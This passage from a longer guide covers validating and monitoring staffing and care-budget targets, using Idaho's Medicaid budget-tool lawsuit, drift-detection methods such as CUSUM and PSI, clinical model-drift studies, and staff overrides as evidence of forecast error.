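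In a care budget, the dollar amount assigned to each need serves the same purpose as a labour standard. In 2022 Idaho raised pay rates for providers who help disabled people live at home, and in 2026 lawmakers reversed part of the increase. According to Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026), lawmakers behind the cut said the rates would still be 33% higher than four years earlier. If a formula kept its old dollar amounts after a 33% rise, each budget would buy about a quarter fewer hours of care, even if the assessor had recorded every need correctly.

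### Testing on the most recent period

Developers usually fit the model to some of the records and measure its error on the rest, which they often choose at random. Each test record then has neighbours from the same week in the training data, and sometimes other records of the same client. The test therefore measures how well the model fills gaps in a period covered by its training data, but in use the model has to predict a new period. Developers can imitate this with a split by time, training on the older records and testing on the newest.

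Suppose a council forecasts weekly hours of home care per client. The average was 10.0 hours in the first month of its records and has risen by 0.1 every month since, reaching 12.3 in month 24. The number of clients stays the same, and the model predicts the average of its training data.

| Comparison | Model predicts | Clients need | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of all 24 months held back | 11.15 | 11.15 | none |
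| Months 21 to 24 held back | 10.95 | 12.15 | 1.2 hours |
| First year of use, after refitting to all 24 months | 11.15 | 12.95 | 1.8 hours |

The random split mixes old and new months in the same proportions on both sides, so the forecast looks perfect on average. The split by time shows that it is already about 10% too low. Even that understates the error, because the council will keep using the forecast for a year while the hours continue to rise.

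A more complex model can make the random test even more misleading. If the model takes the month as an input, it can learn the level of each month from the training records and predict the held-back records from that month very well. But it has no records from month 25. Some models would continue the upward trend, and others would repeat the last level in their training records. The council can find out which kind it has only by splitting the records by time.

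The test version of the model learns nothing from the newest months if they are held back, so developers usually refit the chosen model to all the records after the test. They also have to limit how often they use the same test period. If they try twenty versions and keep the one that does best on months 21 to 24, part of its advantage will be luck, so they need another recent period that none of the versions was trained or tested on. With a language model, the test period should also come after the end of the model's training data. Otherwise that data may describe the storm or strike that disrupted the shifts the model has to plan.

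A test on recent data cannot detect a change that comes after the last record. A test on four winter months is also a poor guide to summer, so it helps to repeat the test with several cut-off dates. Censored demand, which is work that went unrecorded because there were too few staff to do it, is a more serious problem. It can lower the old and new records alike, so a forecast that is too low still passes the test. Only records from fully staffed shifts or a count of unfinished work would reveal it.

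### What Idaho knew about its errors

The department had never checked how many clients received too little, so the closest available figures are estimates by its own staff. Its program manager, Jean Christensen, stated that about 15% of clients might need a higher budget than the one calculated because of their level of need. Snow estimated that up to 10% had inadequate budgets. In a program of about 3,600 people, Christensen's estimate would be about 540 people and Snow's up to 360.

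The state used to have a procedure called reconsideration, in which a person reviewed the program's figure for a client's budget. Reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed, which shows that people who looked at individual cases often disagreed with the formula. The share of all budgets that were too low can't be inferred from this, because clients with a good case were probably more likely to reach review, and reviewers can be generous. The state abolished reconsideration without replacing it with a test of the formula.

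In its other defence, the state showed that the average client spent less than the authorised budget. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho answered that "averages do not negate specifics", since the average client can have enough while hundreds of others do not.

The state's comparison also has a flaw that the court did not mention. Clients had to plan their services within the budget, so spending would normally come out below it whether or not the budget was adequate. This is another case of censored demand, with a limit on money instead of staff. The formula may have had the same problem, because the department built it partly from paid Medicaid claims, which leave out care that clients needed but did not get.

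### A written expiry date

The last check before launch is to record the date when the target will expire unless someone has repeated the other checks. Tests with several cut-off dates help to set this date because they show how fast the error grows. At the imaginary council, a forecast based on all 24 months is 1.15 hours too low at the end of the records, and the shortfall grows by 0.1 hours each month. If the council accepts a shortfall of up to 1.5 hours, the forecast expires after three months. A forecast based on only the latest twelve months starts 0.55 hours too low and lasts nine months, but it covers each season only once, so an unusual winter would distort it more.

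An expiry date protects against neglect but not against a sudden change the week after launch, and it works only if something happens when the date arrives. Idaho's annual recalculation was in effect a one-year limit, but the program kept producing budgets when nobody did the recalculation. Christensen testified that the department had always intended to test the tool regularly and had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit. That may have been sensible for the legal defence, but thousands of people still had budgets from an untested formula. Whoever sets the date should therefore also name the person responsible for the review and the target that applies if the review does not happen, such as the last one that passed.

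### The ruling and the search for a replacement

The court held in 2016 that the tool was so unreliable that it took benefits from people arbitrarily, which violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the formula, so the judge did not prescribe a method. He told the department to work with the clients' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly, but said he was not demanding perfection.

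The ruling also covered the letters that told clients their budgets. The department attached the completed forms but did not explain why a budget had fallen. The court rejected three versions of the letter, and a federal appeals court upheld the first rejection in 2015. In the third version, an assessor could tick a box to show that she had "verified" a change in the client's abilities without stating how.

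Clients had little chance of finding errors in their own data either. Assessors copied scores by hand from a booklet of about 20 pages onto worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Checking historical records cannot catch copying mistakes that assessors make later, so the client is often best placed to notice them. But the department did not allow the booklet as evidence at appeal hearings, citing the publisher's copyright and the risk that people would prepare their answers. The court found that the danger of wrongly cutting someone's care outweighed both concerns.

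The parties settled, and the judge approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised a new tool, which it aimed to finish within two years, and later chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale. Its publisher, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, refused to let clients see the user's manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge, Candy Dale, ruled that the state must either make the manual available to clients who appeal or find another vendor (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*). According to the ACLU of Idaho, she wrote that withholding it throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The state challenged the ruling in 2024, but it stood, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho.

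The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) rejected the accusation by the clients' lawyers that the department had gambled on a secret method. A working group that included those lawyers had compared three tools before the department chose one, and apparently nobody had foreseen a dispute about the manual. The judge nevertheless held the department in contempt for missing a June 2022 court deadline. Federal officials had wanted it to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time, and it had postponed the launch on its own instead of asking the court for an extension. The judge called whether it had substantially complied "a close call". A simple precaution for anyone buying such a tool is to ask before signing whether the people it affects may read the manual.

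The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) describes the department as "back to square one". Lawmakers then cut payments to care providers by $21.8 million. Some argued that the 2022 increases had been meant partly for the new budget tool, which was never put into use, Spokane Public Radio reported.

By September 2025 the state had narrowed the choice to three assessments, which disabled adults and parents were to rate, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *What's New* lists a final recommendation in February 2026, followed by a special master's report and information about a pilot in October 2026. The special master is an expert the court appointed to help finish the work. Until a new system is ready, each client's budget stays at the highest level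 the client has received since July 2011, according to the department's *About the KW Lawsuit*.

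## Monitoring a target in use

A target can pass every check before launch and go wrong a month later, so someone has to keep comparing it with the actual work. That person also has to decide beforehand which figures to follow and how large a change should raise an alarm. Even in medicine, American and European regulators stress the importance of monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*.

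The most useful figures are those closest to the target's purpose. Harm and unmet work come first, such as parcels left on the floor, callers who hang up and missed breaks. The size and direction of the forecast error come next, followed by how often demand exceeds the planned level and, last, changes in the inputs. Inputs are the easiest to monitor because the program already has them and nobody needs to wait for an outcome, but they are only indirect evidence about staffing.

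### Unmet work and forecast error

The imaginary parcel depot can work out how much work arrived on a shift from three counts:

work arriving = work completed + work left at the end − work left at the start

If 22 workers start the day with 100 parcels left over from the day before, complete 2,200 and leave 300, then 2,400 new parcels arrived. At 100 parcels per worker, that is work for 24 people. The depot should also record parcels per worker and breaks taken, in case staff clear a backlog by hurrying.

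Once the depot knows the real demand, it can calculate the average error of the forecast:

mean bias = sum of (actual demand − forecast demand) ÷ number of shifts

Before demand rose, the depot needed 20 workers on average, with a standard deviation of 2. After the 10% rise it needs 22, and the bias is +2 workers. The sign matters because a missing worker costs the depot four times as much as an idle one. Many reports give the mean absolute error instead, which drops the sign. At the depot, this error would increase from 1.6 to 2.3 workers whether the average number needed rose or fell by two.

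A single shift that needs 24 people is weak evidence that the target is wrong, since demand varied that much before. The average of ten shifts varies by only about 0.6 workers, so an average error of two workers over ten shifts is very unlikely to be chance. The depot should calculate the average error separately for days and nights, since opposite errors would cancel out in a combined average.

### How often demand exceeds the planned level

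Coverage shows whether the safety margin in the target still works:

coverage = shifts on which demand stayed within the planned level ÷ all shifts

The depot planned for an 80% chance of having enough workers on a shift, and rounding up to 22 workers made it 84%. After the rise, it is 50%. In 20 shifts, the manager should expect about three short ones before the rise and ten after it. The chance of eight or more short shifts is less than 1% before the rise and about 87% after it, so eight is a reasonable level for an alarm.

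Some programs forecast a range instead of a single level. Coverage is then the share of outcomes that fall inside the range. The employer should count misses above and below the range separately, because a range that holds 80% of outcomes may still have all its misses on the expensive side.

These probabilities assume that shifts are independent of one another. But one busy week can cause four short shifts, which are weaker evidence than four spread over a year. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, worked out how such dependence changes the uncertainty of observed coverage. When the dependence is very strong, the sampling error may not follow the usual bell curve.

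### Changes in the inputs

Banks and other companies often track inputs with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides an input into bins and compares the share of records in each bin with the share in older reference data:

PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose the depot's main input is the number of parcels customers book the day before, converted into a number of workers, and that this input changes in the same way as demand.

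| Workers implied by bookings | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 16% | 2% | 0.26 |
| 18 to 20 | 34% | 14% | 0.19 |
| 20 to 22 | 34% | 34% | 0.00 |
| Over 22 | 16% | 50% | 0.39 |

The total is 0.84, far above 0.2, a common alarm threshold. An equally large fall in bookings would also give 0.84, so the index cannot show whether the target is now too high or too low.

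The index also needs many records. With ten bins and one month of 30 shifts, chance alone produces a value of about 0.3 on average. The chance that at least one bin is empty is more than one in three, and an empty bin leaves the formula undefined. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census-type data that did not change. The index raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150, and on fewer than two with 200.

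Singh recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, as a default for small samples. That advice needs independent confirmation, because testing 14 inputs a day at the 5% level should produce a false alarm on about half of all days, but Singh's tables show false alarms on fewer than one day in 30.

### Charts that add up small errors

A control chart plots each new result against limits based on ordinary variation. The best-known type signals when one result falls more than three standard deviations from the expected value. At the depot, it would signal when a shift needs more than 26 workers or fewer than 14, so it detects a sudden surge quickly but a lasting 10% rise slowly.

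The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of deviations. For each shift the depot first calculates z, the number of standard deviations between actual and expected demand. It then updates two totals, in the form that the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives:

upper sum = the larger of 0 and (previous upper sum + z − k)

lower sum = the larger of 0 and (previous lower sum − z − k)

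The allowance k makes the totals shrink back towards zero when demand is normal. The chart signals when either total exceeds a threshold h. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that setting k at half the shift one wants to find gives the quickest detection for a given rate of false alarms. The depot's rise from 20 to 22 is one standard deviation, so k is 0.5, and h is usually set to 5.

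Here are nine invented shifts after the rise. The last row shows the same chart if the depot records only completed work, which never goes above 22.

| Shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers needed | 23 | 20 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 23 | 24 | 21 | 22 |
| Upper sum, all demand | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Upper sum, completed work | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

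With all demand counted, the chart signals on the ninth shift, though no single shift comes near 26. On average, a two-sided CUSUM with these settings takes about 10 shifts to detect a rise of one standard deviation. A three-sigma chart takes about 44 shifts, because its upper limit is still two standard deviations above the new mean and only 2.3% of shifts exceed it.

The CUSUM is faster even though it raises fewer false alarms. In stable conditions it raises one every 465 shifts on average, according to the software company JMP, compared with one every 370 for the three-sigma chart, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*. Half of the three-sigma chart's first false alarms come within about 257 shifts. A company that runs a CUSUM for each of its 40 depots should expect a false alarm at one of them about every 12 shifts.

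### What weekly patterns do to a chart

All these run lengths assume independent, normally distributed errors with a known mean and standard deviation. Demand at a depot probably varies by day of the week. Suppose it is three workers above average from Thursday to Saturday and lower on the other days. If the chart compares every day with the same average, each busy day adds about 1.0 to the upper sum. By Saturday night the sum is around 3 in an ordinary week, and a little extra demand is enough to set off the alarm.

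The depot could instead estimate the standard deviation from all days together, which gives 3.3 rather than 2. That reduces the false alarms, but a real rise of two workers would then be only 0.6 standard deviations. JMP calculates that a three-sigma chart needs about 119 samples to detect a shift of roughly that size.

A better chart tracks the difference between demand and a forecast that accounts for the weekday. Errors may still persist from one day to the next, for example during a week of bad weather. If the correlation between neighbouring shifts is 0.3, the CUSUM's false alarms would be well under 100 shifts apart by a rough calculation, instead of 465. The depot can check this by running the chart over a past period it believes was stable and counting the alarms.

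Machine learning engineers use a version of CUSUM called the Page–Hinkley test. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) observes that the literature on drift detection hardly discusses ordinary variation in the process, even though a detector's settings should depend on it. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor what data it used to choose the threshold.

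### When the chart contains only completed work

In the table above, the chart based on completed work was at 2.5 after nine shifts, half the alarm level, because the cap removed the largest deviations. On average this chart takes roughly 38 shifts to signal, compared with 10 for the chart of real demand. If the depot also calculates the expected value and the standard deviation from completed work, the chart takes roughly 16 shifts, because the capped records vary less and so each deviation counts for more.

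A larger surge is barely easier to detect from completed work. If mean demand jumped to 30 workers, a chart of real demand would usually signal on the second shift. Completed work would still be 22, so each shift would add at most 0.5 to the chart's running total, and the alarm could not come before the eleventh shift. A three-sigma chart of completed work would never detect a rise of any size, because its limit is 26 and completed work cannot exceed 22.

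### Finding the demand that records leave out

Timestamps are the easiest way to detect unmet demand. If the system logs when each job arrives and when someone starts it, managers can see waits growing even while completed work stays flat. Call centres can also count abandoned calls, but they need to match repeat callers to avoid counting them twice. If interpreters answer 240 calls in an hour and 30 callers hang up, 18 of whom ring again and get through, demand was 240 + 30 − 18 = 252 callers.

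Logs don't record people who never call or care that has no field in the chart, so an employer also needs someone who doesn't rely on the system to count these periodically. An observer could follow randomly chosen shifts or phone randomly chosen clients to ask about missed visits. The sample has to be random because managers tend to remember the worst days.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly proposes that hospitals where one AI program grades another's work use a CUSUM to chart how often clinicians disagree with the automated grade. In its example, the automated scores for medical notes hold steady while clinicians who audit the notes find more and more of them missing follow-up instructions. A hospital could chart the gap between timed and inferred nursing hours in the same way.

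The most direct method is to put more people on some shifts than the target requires, so that the cap no longer hides demand. Research on stock control suggests such tests can be worth their cost. *On the Hardness of Inventory Management with Censored Demand Data* (2017) cites a 1999 result by Lariviere and Porteus that it can be optimal to stock more than usual to learn about demand.

At the depot, a test shift with 28 workers would cover nearly any demand. If mean demand has risen to 22 workers, each test shift costs about 300 more than a normal one, mostly in wages for idle workers. Ten test shifts would then cost about 3,000 extra and measure mean demand to within about 1.2 workers. Correcting the target would save 173 per shift, recovering the cost of the test in under 18 shifts. If demand has not risen, the ten shifts would cost about 7,750 extra and show that the existing target was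 right.

The depot should choose the test shifts by lottery, because otherwise the manager may put the extra workers on days when a rush is already expected. It should also tell staff to work at the standard pace, because otherwise everyone may slow down to fill the time.

### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

A change in the inputs does not necessarily make a target worse. If the depot's customers start booking two days ahead instead of one, the pattern of bookings will change sharply but the work will stay the same. If parcels get bulkier, the depot will be short of staff even though the bookings look normal.

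In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients to build a monitor for a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. The monitor compares the model's recent outputs with older ones over a 14-day window, so it does not need to wait for outcomes. It detected no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. It detected a shift when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests, and the model then became noticeably worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease.

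The length of the period also affected whether a shift was detected. Subasri and colleagues found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole but found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A yearly check of a staffing target could likewise miss a bad month.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation in which a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Input monitors gave no reliable warning of the fall. A detector based on actual errors worked when outcomes arrived at once, but when they arrived a month late it never signalled during the simulated period of about five weeks. Such a detector is better suited to staffing, where depot managers know by the end of the shift how many parcels came in, than to a care budget, which may take a year to show its effects.

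*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) addresses the opposite error, in which detectors of input shift raise false alarms over harmless shifts. It offers a method that looks for signs of worse predictions instead. On hospital data, the method kept false alarms low and detected harmful shifts about as well as standard methods. It is useful where outcomes come late, but it estimates harm without observing it.

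An employer that gets outcomes promptly can monitor both the incoming data and the forecast errors. Oliveira and Silva (2026), in *Two-phase drift monitoring and automatic retraining (TPDM-AR) for electric load forecasting*, treat an alarm on raw electricity demand as a preliminary sign and retrain the forecast only if its errors also stay high. They had to tune each detector on a month without drift, and one detector needed such an unusual setting that they warn others not to copy it.

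### Good rankings with wrong levels

Developers often judge a prediction model by how well it ranks cases. The usual measure is the c-statistic, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a person who later has the event received a higher score than one who does not. The depot's target depends on the size of the forecast, but adding two workers to every forecast would not change the ranking of busy and quiet shifts. A ranking measure therefore cannot detect the depot's problem.

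*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes how Davis and colleagues (2017) built models to predict kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals, using patients from 2003, and tested them on later patients up to 2012. The c-statistic stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The same article describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. In 2001 it predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%, and by 2011 it predicted 7.6% when the actual rate was 2.8%.

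Newer models have the same weakness. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that ranked new patients by risk very well, with an area under the curve close to 0.90, but predicted about 63% more cases than occurred.

Errors in predicted probabilities directly affect resource decisions. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes adding up the admission probabilities of everyone in an emergency department to estimate how many beds managers will need. If the model gives each of 50 patients a 40% chance of admission, the estimate is 20 beds. If the true chance has fallen to 30%, the hospital prepares five beds too many, even if the model still ranks every patient correctly by risk.

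The largest recent study is *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025). It examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of a hospital stay or death within 90 days, using 27.8 million yearly scores for 7.2 million veterans between 2016 and 2021. The area under the curve and overall accuracy hardly changed, but the predicted risks became wrong for the patients at highest risk. In the top tenth by predicted risk, the share who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, equivalent to 18,288 more people flagged unnecessarily.

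Most of that fall came from a drop in the share of all veterans with the event, from 3.8% to 3.0%. The score is a rank, so the top tenth always contains about a tenth of patients, even when fewer of them have the event. That drop alone would lower the figure from 18.3% to about 14.5%. The fixed quota of high-risk patients had become too large for the number of events, much as a fixed staffing target can become too large for the work.

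Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift before the pandemic. Hospital stays may also have fallen in 2020 because some patients who needed care stayed away, in which case part of the apparent overestimate is unrecorded demand. When Kolla's team rebuilt the model without the inputs that had shifted, the drift remained, so a list of those inputs would not have shown how to fix it.

### What comparisons of detectors found

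Dozens of programs are meant to detect drift, and two benchmarks from 2026 compare the common ones. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, including electricity and weather records. They shuffled the records to remove existing drift, inserted a change at a random point and repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change.

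SEED and STEPD, two detectors that compare recent results with older ones, did best overall. Nearly all detectors did worse when the change was gradual. A detector that used only the inputs ranked first when the researchers scrambled the inputs, but nearly last when they changed the outcomes and not the inputs.

CUSUM ranked between about sixth and twelfth on average, and Page–Hinkley was near the bottom even after tuning. This is consistent with the ten-shift delay at the depot, which assumes a known standard deviation and a fixed forecast. In the benchmark, the model kept learning after each record, so its errors could fade before a running total reached the threshold. The result suggests that an employer whose forecast updates every day should be less confident in a CUSUM of the forecast's errors.

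The forecasting model can matter as much as the detector. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran the same detectors on the errors of different models, using artificial data with gradual drift. In this table, DDM is a detector that signals when the error rate rises.

| Detector | Model it monitors | Average delay (records) | Drifts missed | Records between false alarms |
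|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Naive Bayes | 2,858 | 60% | 91,195 |
| CUSUM | Hoeffding tree | 975 | 40% | 70,801 |
| DDM | Naive Bayes | 2,689 | 70% | 238,456 |
| DDM | Hoeffding tree | 711 | 40% | 1,408 |

A vendor's figures for a detector are therefore of little use unless the vendor tested it with the employer's own forecast. The delays also show that these programs need a lot of data. A company that handles thousands of calls a day can wait for 975 records, but a depot that charts one figure per shift would wait more than two and a half years for them.

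Tuning a drift detector to avoid false alarms can make it miss real drift. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune several detectors so that they raised no false alarms on stable data. DDM and a related detector raised them at every setting tried. Page–Hinkley stopped raising them only at a threshold where it missed every drift in one standard test.

Results closer to staffing look better, but they come from the system's own developers. *DriftGuard* (2026) monitors supply-chain forecasts with four detectors and signals when three agree. It reports finding 98% of drifts, with a median delay of five days and a false positive rate of 3%. If that rate applies to each daily check, a planner would get about one false alarm a month per forecast, which is manageable for one forecast but not for a thousand.

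### Planned levels that adjust after each error

Some forecasting programs correct their own coverage. Conformal prediction sets a range, or an upper level, from the size of past forecast errors, and normally assumes that new data resembles old data. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops that assumption by changing the setting after every result:

new miss rate setting = old setting + γ × (intended miss rate − miss)

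The miss value is 1 if demand exceeded the planned level and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of each step. The depot's intended miss rate is 20%. With γ at 0.05, a short shift lowers the setting by four percentage points and a covered shift raises it by one, so the steps cancel out when one shift in five is short. The first short shift would raise the planned level from 21.7 to 22.0 workers. After the 10% rise in demand, the level would take roughly 16 shifts to reach 23.3, still a little below the correct 23.7.

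The method's guarantee holds however demand behaves, but only for the average over a long run, as *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) stresses. *SPLICE* (2026), which uses the method to fill gaps in hourly records, calculates that with its settings the guaranteed limit on the error falls below one percentage point only after 9,980 steps. It adds that this is a worst case and that measured coverage came much closer to the intended level. After 100 shifts at the depot, the method guarantees only that between 0% and 40% of them were short, a range too wide to be useful.

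Average coverage can also hide a period of poor coverage. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) tested adaptive conformal inference on artificial data with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage over whole runs was between 91% and 96%, but the standard methods were slow to return to the target after a sudden change in the data. The paper's method, which also recalculates past errors with the updated model, recovered much faster.

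Unrecorded demand remains a problem. The adjustment needs only a yes or no after each shift, which the depot can supply by recording whether work was left over. But the program then calculates the new level from past errors, and errors based on completed work cannot exceed the cap, so the planned level could stay at 22 however many shifts run short. Even with full records, the method restores coverage by widening the margin and leaves the forecast two workers too low, so the mean bias still needs a separate chart.

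### Small sites and subgroups

The same percentage change takes longer to detect at a small site, because ordinary variation is larger in proportion. A depot a quarter of the size needs five workers on average. If jobs arrive independently, the standard deviation is about one worker, so a 10% rise is only half a standard deviation. The CUSUM takes about 38 shifts to detect it, instead of 10. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 cuts the delay to about 27 shifts, but false alarms come every 168 shifts instead of every 465.

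Data from real hospitals shows the same difficulty. *AEGIS* compared batches of patients from one hospital with batches from another, using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on 34 inputs. At the threshold chosen beforehand, the system raised no false alarms, but it caught every difference between the hospitals only when batches had at least 500 patients. A rural clinic may take months to see that many patients.

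Groups with few records contributed the least data to the model, so its predictions for them often have the weakest basis. Yet analysts are tempted to leave these groups out of monitoring, or to monitor only the total. Participants in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* commonly reported that a model worked well for one group of patients and failed when they tried it on others.

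A separate chart for each group helps, but its threshold must be chosen carefully. *KAISEN* (2026) used a CUSUM to follow the gap in performance between groups of patients in 48 simulated runs. At one threshold, it detected 40 of the 48 changes. All 27 false alarms came from five runs that shared the same random draw of data, and seven of the eight misses came from runs with a different draw. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default threshold. Each site has to set one from its own stable data, weighing the consequences of a late alarm against the staff time taken up by false ones.

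Small sites also need to keep their records for longer. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a trial of shared monitoring for chest X-ray software, the system deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers could not re-analyse one site's data. Under the same rule, the small depot would on average have lost its first records of the rise before its chart signalled.

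## Overrides and complaints from staff as evidence of error

Staff often learn that a target is wrong before a control chart signals. The supervisor at the imaginary parcel depot may hear on Monday that a furniture shop will send its first load on Wednesday. A nurse can see that a patient is confused and keeps climbing out of bed, hours before she has time to record it. The program has neither fact. If the supervisor or the nurse changes the target or complains about it, the employer gains evidence that its other records don't contain.

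A single override is weak evidence that a target was wrong. People also change targets because extra staff make a shift easier or because the month's budget is nearly spent. The employer can tell these motives apart only by recording each override and comparing it with what happened afterwards.

### What to record

The override log should record the system's original number, the number the person chose, the time of the change and the reason. If the system overwrites the original number, nobody can later work out whether the override was an improvement. After the shift, someone should add the outcome, including how much work arrived, how much remained at the end and whether staff missed breaks.

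The log should also include shifts that nobody changed, for comparison, along with overrides that a manager refused and complaints from people who have no power to change anything. Anyone with the records can check a complaint about a specific shift, such as the night shift on 12 March, but not a general complaint that staffing is terrible.

The reason for an override suggests which part of the system to repair. Suppose a supervisor adds two workers. If a customer has announced a sale, the forecast lacks an input. If parcels have become bulkier, the labour standard is out of date. If nobody on the roster can drive a forklift, the optimiser lacks a constraint. If everyone is exhausted after a month at full pace, the employer may have chosen the wrong objective. A short list of reasons with room for a comment is enough to record this, since a supervisor who has to fill in a long form during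 a rush will probably stop overriding or pick the first reason listed.

### A biased forecast in the log

In the depot example, demand has risen by 10%, but the program still forecasts a need for 20 workers and sets a target of 22. The supervisor may change the target. Over 40 shifts, she raises it 14 times, lowers it twice and leaves it unchanged 24 times. If each override were equally likely to raise or lower the target, the chance of at least 14 increases in 16 overrides would be about 0.2%.

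That rules out coincidence, but she may just like a full roster. To find out, the depot compares the forecast with the number of workers each shift needed, counting any parcels left on the floor.

| Supervisor's decision | Shifts | Forecast need | Actual need | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the target | 14 | 20 | 23.5 | +3.5 |
| Left it alone | 24 | 20 | 21.25 | +1.25 |
| Lowered it | 2 | 20 | 20.5 | +0.5 |
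| All shifts | 40 | 20 | 22 | +2 |

The shifts she raised were much busier than the others, so she could tell in advance which ones would be hard. The shifts she left alone also needed more workers than forecast. The whole forecast is therefore too low, and she has been correcting only the worst cases. An analyst who looked only at the 14 raised shifts would estimate the bias at 3.5 workers per shift and add too many. The right correction is two workers per shift, the average over all 40 shifts.

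Overrides can save money on average even if most of them prove unnecessary. At the depot's costs, an extra worker breaks even if the depot needs that worker on one shift in five. If it needs the worker on one shift in four, the average gain is 0.25 × 600 − 0.75 × 150 = 37.50 per override, even though three overrides in four look like mistakes in the log. An employer that rated supervisors by the share of overrides that proved necessary would discourage useful overrides.

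### Comparing sites

Override rates mean little without the outcomes. Here are four invented depots that use the same program.

| Depot | Targets raised | Targets lowered | Actual need minus forecast | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 35% | 5% | +2 | The forecast is too low |
| East | 35% | 5% | 0 | The supervisor prefers extra staff |
| South | 1% | 1% | +2 | The forecast is too low and nobody corrects it |
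| West | 20% | 20% | 0 | The forecast is right on average but may miss local events |

A company that looked only at override rates would investigate North and East but not South, although South has the same error as North and no one there is correcting it. South's supervisor may have no time to look at the target, or head office may have reprimanded the last person who changed one. Complaints have the same weakness, because a site with no complaints may have good targets or staff who have given up complaining.

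At West, the company should compare the supervisor's numbers with the program's on the shifts she changed. If hers are closer to the actual need, she has information that the program lacks, and her comments may show what it is. If hers are further away, her overrides add errors that cancel out in the average.

### When overrides helped and when they did harm

Letting staff override a system's decisions can make results worse. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants' overrides at a retailer of replacement car parts reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining products. This is probably because years of sales records already contained most of what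 merchants knew about older products, while new products had little history for the program to use.

If the same holds for staffing, overrides should be most useful just after a change, such as a new site opening or a new contract starting, when old data is least reliable.

The size of an override also matters. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies where planners adjusted a program's forecasts by hand. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy in three of the companies. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. One explanation is that planners made large changes when they knew something specific and small ones out of habit.

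Upward adjustments were much less likely than downward ones to improve the forecast, and more often went in the wrong direction. A run of upward overrides can therefore come from optimistic planners, so the depot has to check its supervisor's 14 increases against actual demand. But that study measured accuracy, and an upward override at the depot can save money even if it makes the forecast less accurate.

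Some overrides reveal work that the program ignores. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examined orders for 19,417 product-store combinations at five supermarkets. Store managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. The results suggested that they were allowing for the work of unpacking and shelving, which the ordering program left out. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the handling work more evenly than the managers had, with similar stock levels.

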